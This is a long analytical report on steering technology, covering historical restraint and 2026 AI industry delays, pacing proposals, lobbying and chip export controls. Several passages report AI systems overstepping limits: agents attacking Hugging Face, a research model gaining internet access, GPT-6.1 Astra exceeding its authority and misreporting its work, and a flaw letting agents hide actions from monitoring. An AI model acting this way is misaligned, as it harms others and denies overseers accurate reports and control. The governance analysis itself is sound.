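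The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam and were destroying the ozone layer. Governments first agreed to halve consumption by the end of the century and then, as evidence of the damage grew, to end it. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to other chemicals. CFCs were profitable for manufacturers, and each country could have gained by letting others bear the cost of replacing them. Even so, production has nearly ended, and refrigerators now use other chemicals.

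The Montreal Protocol worked because CFCs had substitutes, as a determinist would point out, but those substitutes were partly a result of the restrictions. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and stepped it up again in 1986 as a treaty approached. It was less clear in 1982 than in 1992 that CFCs had good substitutes.

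Violations were also easy to detect, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

Scientists who stood to gain from genetic engineering were the first to restrain it. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. For example, researchers would do the more dangerous experiments in sealed laboratories or use bacteria too weak to survive outside. A few experiments remained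 off limits. In 1976 the American government turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years.

As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. It delayed some experiments by about seven months and changed the terms on which they resumed. Nobody at Asilomar was trying to stop genetic engineering for good, so the case does not contradict the determinist's claim. It is also a weaker precedent for AI than it may appear, because there were few researchers, most relied on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Genentech, which turned recombinant DNA into a business, was founded in 1976.

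### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Opponents of nuclear power used protests, lawsuits, licensing rules and referendums against a technology that offered plentiful electricity. The results differed greatly between countries with access to the same designs. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last three in April 2023. The United States nearly stopped building reactors, but they still supply almost a fifth of its electricity, so Barnett and colleagues overstate the change when they write that the country nearly ended nuclear power.

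Politics was only one cause of nuclear power's decline. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the 1970s because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Safety rules added to those costs, so it is hard to say how much of the decline people chose. Barnett and colleagues are right that coal and gas made the choice easier. Even so, giving up reactors meant dirtier air or higher bills for some time, and some countries accepted that.

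Some consider nuclear weapons the true test of efforts to control a technology, because no other weapon is nearly as powerful. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists there withheld results showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes Arvin Quist's judgement that Germany's programme might have looked very different if its scientists had seen these results. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from the literature on this period that a plan that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals, and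 that a new technology can make ambitious agreements politically possible for a short time.

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Six countries have built nuclear weapons since Kennedy's warning, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, has 191 members, according to Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation*.

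The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine exaggerates what restraint achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he presented the spread of weapons as the result of not having one. Knox and Squassoni (2021) note that earlier that year the Defense Department had predicted only eight more nuclear states, or twelve in all. It expected factors such as cost, lack of military need, legal limits and moral pressure to hold the rest back. The actual total is only somewhat lower than that forecast. But experts have a poor record of predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, which Yusuf (2016) calls a paradox given how closely it has been studied.

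Countries have given up nuclear weapons, or programmes to build them, for many reasons. Sweden and Switzerland stopped early because of the cost, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes as they moved from military to civilian rule. Other governments used force or diplomatic pressure to halt the programmes of Iraq, Libya and Syria. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

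Japan and West Germany could have built nuclear weapons but relied instead on an American promise to defend them. A determinist can therefore argue that the countries with the strongest need and no powerful ally built the bomb, as the theory predicts. But the American promise was a political choice, made partly to keep allies from building their own bombs. Control efforts did not prevent or eliminate nuclear weapons, but they helped limit how many governments have them and on what terms. No country has used one in war since 1945.

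### Redirection: the case of solar power

Governments can make alternatives to a technology cheaper instead of banning it. Drago's main example is renewable energy, and solar power is the clearest case. For decades solar electricity cost far more than electricity from coal, so ordinary buyers had no reason to choose it. The American government bought panels for satellites and, from the mid-1970s, bought them in bulk for use on the ground. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. From 2000 a German law guaranteed owners a fixed price for their solar electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers, many with help from local governments, built large factories to meet the demand these policies created, and China later became the biggest buyer as well.

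The price of a solar module has fallen from $106 per watt in the 1970s to about $0.10, according to Business Renewables Centre-Canada, an industry group. The total cost of solar power, which also includes installation and other equipment, has fallen less, according to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025). The industry group gives a learning rate of 20.2%, which means the price drops by about a fifth each time the total capacity ever installed doubles.

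Whether solar power would have become cheap without subsidies depends on why the price fell. Suppose panels start at $10 per watt and get 20% cheaper each time capacity doubles. After 15 doublings, they cost about 35 cents per watt. If subsidies make capacity double every two years, this takes 30 years. If only owners of satellites and remote cabins buy panels, and capacity doubles every five years, it takes 75 years, or 45 years longer. But if panels became cheaper mainly because of outside advances, such as better ways of purifying silicon for computer chips, the subsidies saved much less time. Capacity and outside knowledge grew together, so the price record alone doesn't show how much each lowered the price.

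French cotton spinners kept their gains after the Napoleonic blockade ended, which is some evidence that early support can have lasting effects. But supporting an alternative does not remove the original technology. The world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year, despite support for other energy sources.

### What the historical record leaves out

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because weapons that were never built are easily forgotten. His examples include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and a bomb proposed by Edward Teller that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most abandoned them.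 Maas counts about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need checking.

Restraint can seem to fail much more often than it does if historians overlook abandoned technologies. Suppose that, of 100 dangerous but useful technologies, people built 60 and abandoned 40. If historians know about all 60 but only 10 of the others, restraint will seem to have failed 86% of the time, when it actually failed 60% of the time.

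Maas's list may have the opposite bias, because people also abandon technologies that do not work. If 30 of the 40 abandoned technologies would have been useless, only 70 cases tested restraint, and it failed in 60 of them, again 86%. Some of his entries look doubtful for this reason. He attributes the decline of the electric car in the early 20th century to people's taste for touring and their view of petrol cars as more masculine, but batteries of that time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. A bomb as large as Teller's would have had few military uses. Maas recognises that motives are hard to establish, but says that in a few cases concern about risk, treaties or public opinion does seem to have been decisive. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, a version of the same essay, he writes that he does not yet think restraint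 of AI is warranted.

Katja Grace, a researcher quoted in *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable*, goes further than Maas and says that the world "barely pursues any technologies". That is true if we count every machine someone could build, but most of those machines would be worthless. Her better point is that safety or ethical worries have also slowed some technologies that would be worth a lot of money.

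Barnett and colleagues reply to the cloning case that one generation of restraint is little evidence, and simple arithmetic partly supports them. If the chance of someone cloning a person were 10% each year, the chance of no human clone in the 30 years since Dolly's birth would be only 4%. It would be 40% if the yearly chance were 3%, and 74% if it were 1%. The record so far is therefore strong evidence against a 10% yearly risk but does little to distinguish 1% from 3%. Over a century, restraint would have a 37% chance of lasting if the yearly risk were 1%, but only about a 5% chance if it were 3%.

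The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a "technological completion conjecture": if technological development does not cease, people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities. Because the conjecture gives no date, no period of restraint could refute it, and someone could accept it and still support a ban lasting centuries.

### The cases compared

The table compares the cases by the determinist's three conditions and by how easily others can detect a violation, since nobody can enforce an agreement if violations go undetected. The ratings are rough judgements, and knowing how each case ended may have influenced them.

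| Case | What steering changed | Size of advantage | Speed of advantage | Substitutes | Detecting violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery | Terms; perhaps when | Large | Years | Foreign-built machines | Hard |
| Encryption | Form, for about a decade | Large | Immediate | Foreign software | Very hard |
| Human cloning | Whether, so far | Small | Decades | Fertility treatment | Hard before a birth |
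| CFCs | Whether producers still make them | Moderate | Immediate | Good ones, after some research | Easy |
| Recombinant DNA | When, by months; terms | Large | Years | Few | Hard |
| Nuclear power | Whether and when, in some countries; terms | Moderate | A decade or more | Coal, gas and others | Easy |
| Nuclear weapons | Terms, including which states have them | Very large | Years | Alliances, for some states | Fairly easy |
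| Solar power (redirection) | When, by a disputed number of years | Small at first | Decades | Fossil fuels | Not relevant |

The world did not permanently give up a technology that met all three conditions in any of these cases, so none of them refutes the determinist's narrow claim. But few of them test it. Nuclear weapons meet the conditions only for states without a protector, and nobody tried to stop recombinant DNA altogether. In most of the few cases that do support the claim, one government was trying to keep a lead over others.

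The cases are much stronger evidence against the conclusion that people can only hasten a decisive technology or wait for it, because people changed something in each one. People can also create substitutes, although the determinist's conditions seem to assume that nature fixes which ones exist. Companies developed replacements for CFCs under threat of regulation, governments paid for solar panels until they were competitive, and the United States offered its allies protection in place of nuclear weapons of their own.

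AI probably meets the size condition, although economists disagree about how much it will raise growth. It meets the speed condition better than most technologies in the table, because developers can sell each new model as soon as they finish it. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. Neither is true of AI. He also lists public aversion as a factor that helped, but in 2022 he thought it was weak or absent for AI.

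People disagree about whether AI has substitutes. Drago thinks tools that assist workers could compete with full automation. Nuclear alliances suggest another kind of substitute, since a country might agree not to train the most advanced systems if it had secure access to someone else's. It would have to trust the supplier, much as Japan has had to trust the United States for nuclear protection.

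AI development is easier to detect than encryption, at least for now. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026; not the Barnett at Mechanize) points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of these chips are in a small number of large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all of them. Inspectors could look for such sites much as they look for uranium enrichment plants. Fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, so other countries might also notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme.

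An AI model is much harder to control once it exists. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete a dangerous model but could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Peter Barnett therefore thinks that restrictions should prevent such models from being trained. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI, but deletion would be just as hard to prove if he were wrong about a halt.

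Better methods also make training easier to hide. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, matching it would take 100 chips after about six years at the slower rate, or less than two years at the faster one. Developers might also learn to spread a training run over many small sites. An agreement that relied on counting chips would therefore have to restrict some research too, or it would become less effective every year.

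## What AI firms have changed by their own choices

Governments and scientists imposed most of the restraints on earlier technologies. In AI, private firms have made most of the decisions about what to build and when to release it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a firm had decided otherwise, but how long its rivals took to do the same thing gives a rough idea of how much the decision mattered.

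### Choices that sped up or redirected AI

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the design of the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which GPUs can do quickly. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later. Publishing the design probably saved other developers a few years at most, although Drago believes that choices such as this one brought general AI decades closer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had described the transformer's central mechanism, called attention, in 2014, so other groups already knew about it. Google would also have struggled to keep the design secret, since all eight researchers later left the company.

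OpenAI's bet on larger models was harder to replace. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the model grows, by about 16% for each tenfold increase in size, given enough data and computation. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Huawei described a model of similar size eleven months later. But Huawei was following a published success, so the eleven months show only how long it took to copy OpenAI, which had spent the money without knowing whether the trend would continue.

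The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 had a clearer effect on timing, because two rivals already had similar systems and were holding them back. Google had shown a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but let only small groups try it. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. Both firms launched chatbots in March 2023, within four months of ChatGPT. They might have waited longer without OpenAI's release, but nobody knows how long. ChatGPT contained little new technology, and Altman now calls it a "bumbling preview", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

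Meta and DeepSeek changed the terms on which people could use AI. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them online. A company cannot recall parameters once others have copied them. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training a version of Llama to follow instructions. In July Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it for free. Open language models had existed before, including BLOOM, which was as large as GPT-3 and was released by an international group of researchers in 2022, but Meta's were much better for their size.

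DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. But Alibaba had published the weights of a smaller reasoning model two months before R1, so people would have had open reasoning models without DeepSeek. No single developer could end open-weight releases by stopping its own, because several Chinese firms now release open-weight models close to the frontier.

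### Control of research inputs

Firms can make choices on this scale because they control most of what AI research needs. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Industry models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters as university models. American government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI research in 2021, while firms worldwide spent over $340 billion on AI, although the second figure covers much more than research.

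Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. "Notable" is a broader category than "largest", so these figures cannot be combined with those from the earlier study of the largest models to show one trend.

University researchers can propose a different direction, but few can build a large model to test it. The concentration of frontier research in a few companies would also make an agreement easier to reach, since those companies could change what most frontier researchers work on. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun such a change on a small scale, moving dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving over a hundred more.

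### What developers held back

In an early attempt to withhold a language model, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but kept the full version private until November because it feared misuse. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released a replica they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

By 2026, a leading model was far too expensive for two graduates to copy. By February of that year, Anthropic had trained a model in Mythos, its most capable class. The model's protections against use in cyberattacks were not ready, so the company gave it only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路*). The public got access in June. In October, Amodei cited the four-month delay as one of nine costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

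Amodei also said that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro almost seven weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's restraint may still have delayed access to the strongest hacking abilities, which the index does not measure separately.

The delay did not ruin Anthropic. The company kept selling its other models, and its revenue run rate rose about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026. This is good evidence against the claim that a developer must release its best model immediately or fail.

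OpenAI's pauses followed a series of incidents. Its agents attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, similar but less severe incidents came to light at Anthropic and elsewhere, and an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet in September. Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* on 19 August that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in Astra. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

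The September pause was shorter. It followed the incident on 20 September and lasted at most eleven days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting its models off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents test its defences and fixed the flaws they found. The company later said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, but it gave no figure.

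In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Business customers dislike these faults too, because an agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work can cost them money. Competition for customers may therefore have encouraged the cancellation as well as making it expensive.

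Amodei then announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued, which made up for some of the lost time. Anthropic is also holding back new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

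| What the developer held back | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos-class model | About four months, to June 2026 | Unfinished safeguards against cyberattacks | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | At most eleven days, to 1 October | A research model had gained internet access | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November | It exceeded its authority and reported its work poorly | Claude Fable 5.2 and several Gemini 4 models |
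| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Security and alignment | GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon |

Rivals kept releasing models during each of these delays. The delays changed when particular products arrived and what safeguards they had, but they probably did much less to slow the industry. In Gan's model of a race between three developers, a slowdown by one has only about a quarter of the effect of a rule common to all three.

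Outsiders also cannot fully check what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by an engineer who uses AI agents, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pre-training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, before it listed its shares. A false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei's essay appeared. The rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, but investors evidently did not panic about the six-week delay.

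### The attempt to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Pachocki and Kaplan (now at Anthropic), signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

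Amodei did so on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He also answered the old objection that researchers would have nothing useful to do during a pause. He had agreed with it in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from studying existing models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

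His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed to only the first step.

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and connected it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that firms could instead keep new capabilities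 from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but do nothing to prevent accidents inside the companies, where the summer's incidents began. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a common slowdown and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026.

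The second step raises a legal problem because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a court might treat a joint slowdown as one. Amodei therefore asked for a government waiver. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman's reply that firms need not wait for an exemption or a law before they start making AI safer. Altman is right about evaluators, since each firm can admit them without consulting its rivals. An agreement between two firms to delay their next models is legally much riskier.

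#### What the evaluators got

Anthropic had planned to give its evaluators desks, badges and laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The evaluators had begun work by 30 November. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

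Even limited access can reveal problems that a company has missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this by late October.

OpenAI matched the pledge on evaluators within hours, far faster than developers copied Anthropic's safety framework. The pledge required little at first and was easy to announce. Recruitment may also spread a firm's practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account,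 and thezvi notes that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also acknowledges that a firm influences others more when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

#### Proposals since October

The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October Altman discussed with his staff three possible ways of pacing the industry, but doubts that all the frontier developers would agree on one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers promise not to train models beyond a certain level until researchers had reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring them. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

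The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Developers can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and divide it into tokens the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would leave developers another way to advance. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

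On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman endorsed evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition, saying that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The company complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and promised to publish its own perplexity over time. If others did the same, each firm could see more easily whether its rivals were still racing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing often depends on firms being able to see this.

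Amodei proposed a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it can use it for safety research. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. A waiting period limits how often AI can improve its successor, however fast the research becomes. If each new model had to wait before helping to build the next, there could be at most 26 rounds of improvement a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. At present the rule barely slows Anthropic, because it trains such models much less often than every 14 days and its older models can continue the research during the wait. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

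Some critics think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar says slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. That is an argument against the United States pausing alone, but it does not explain why a pause that also covered China would be undesirable. Amodei also opposes a pause because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely.

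### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics also suspect the leading firms of asking for rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. He argues that companies in that position should not police themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that complicated rules favour companies with many lawyers. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, makes a similar charge about countries and claims that Amodei's plan would preserve an American monopoly.

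Fixed costs are the clearest way rules could protect the leaders. If audits, evaluators and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue run rate in July 2026, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Most start-ups would be exempt, but a challenger would have to start paying these costs just as it began to threaten the leaders.

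A joint slowdown could also hurt customers. Zhu found that buyers have gained mostly from new models, so if the leading firms agreed to release fewer, they might save on training while customers waited longer for better value.

A speed limit that bound only the leaders would weaken their position, because followers could keep working while the leaders waited. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a 90-day wait could remove much of the leaders' advantage. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on copying from American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and these would prevent Chinese developers from catching up during the wait. Chinese developers would therefore have good reason to see the package as an attempt to keep them behind, even if the speed limit was meant for safety.

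A rule may also be needed even if the firms gain from it. Stricter inspections, for example, may make passengers safer even if an airline with an excellent safety record profits from them. The objection is strongest against letting the firms write the rules, decide when they have complied, or negotiate in private how fast to develop AI. It is weaker against independent evaluators and published results, which expose the leading firms to more criticism than their smaller rivals.

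### Lobbying

Firms can change what the whole industry does by influencing the law. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million, and Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million.

Much larger sums go into elections. In August 2025, Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and other backers launched Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light and uniform national rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The two sides partly offset each other's influence, so neither sum shows how much the law would change if its donors stopped giving.

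The firms have also taken different positions on bills. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill on transparency, which became law.

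A company's public statements can differ from its lobbying. Axios reported in September 2026 that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, and Altman welcomed consistent federal requirements. A company could reasonably oppose state audits and support federal ones, because following fifty different sets of rules would be expensive. The test of OpenAI's position is whether it supports a federal bill with audits as strict as those it opposed in the states.

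Anthropic faced a similar complaint in October, after someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with Congress. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin charged that the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi thought the draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

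In an essay on 30 November, Amodei took a different position. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Public criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, and so may the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections, which took place between the leak and the essay.

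## What governments have changed

Amodei wants a federal minimum standard because a law can bind every competitor at once, which no firm can do alone. Governments can also influence developers by controlling who gets chips and by choosing whose models to buy. The clearest evidence that a government changed something is that a firm withdrew a product or missed a release soon after the government acted. A new law or signed agreement is weaker evidence, since firms may already have been doing what it requires.

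### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. It has since tightened and loosened the rules several times, and Chinese developers have usually found other ways to get computing power.

| Date | Change | What Chinese developers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that are both powerful and quick to exchange data with each other | Nvidia's H800, which has slower connections |
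| October 2023 | Restricts powerful chips whatever the speed of their connections | Weaker chips such as the H20, and rented chips abroad |
| April 2025 | Blocks the H20, then allows it again within months | Rented chips abroad |
| January 2026 | Allows licensed sales of the more powerful H200 | The H200, if Beijing also agreed |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Small rented clusters, domestic chips and smuggled ones |

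Nvidia designed the H800 chip to stay just within the first US export rules. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the revised 2023 rules restricted chips by performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size, instead of connection speed. But Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were barred from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited this.

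In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia could ship at most half as many to China as to American customers for domestic use, and the chips faced a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials hoped to slow China's efforts to make its own chips while keeping Nvidia's newest designs out of reach. The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so it limited imports, and about 600,000 H200s were left in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

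The Commerce Department had issued its rule on rented chips a day earlier. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The limit equals that of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model.

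#### How far the controls hold China back

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. The share is about a third for computing power that can train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than domestic ones. ChinaTalk models how much later China would reach a given level of computing power because of the rule. By the end of 2028, the delay is a little over a month for every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually stops. If the effect is proportional, stopping half of the rented computing power would delay China by more than five months, and stopping a fifth would delay it by just over two.

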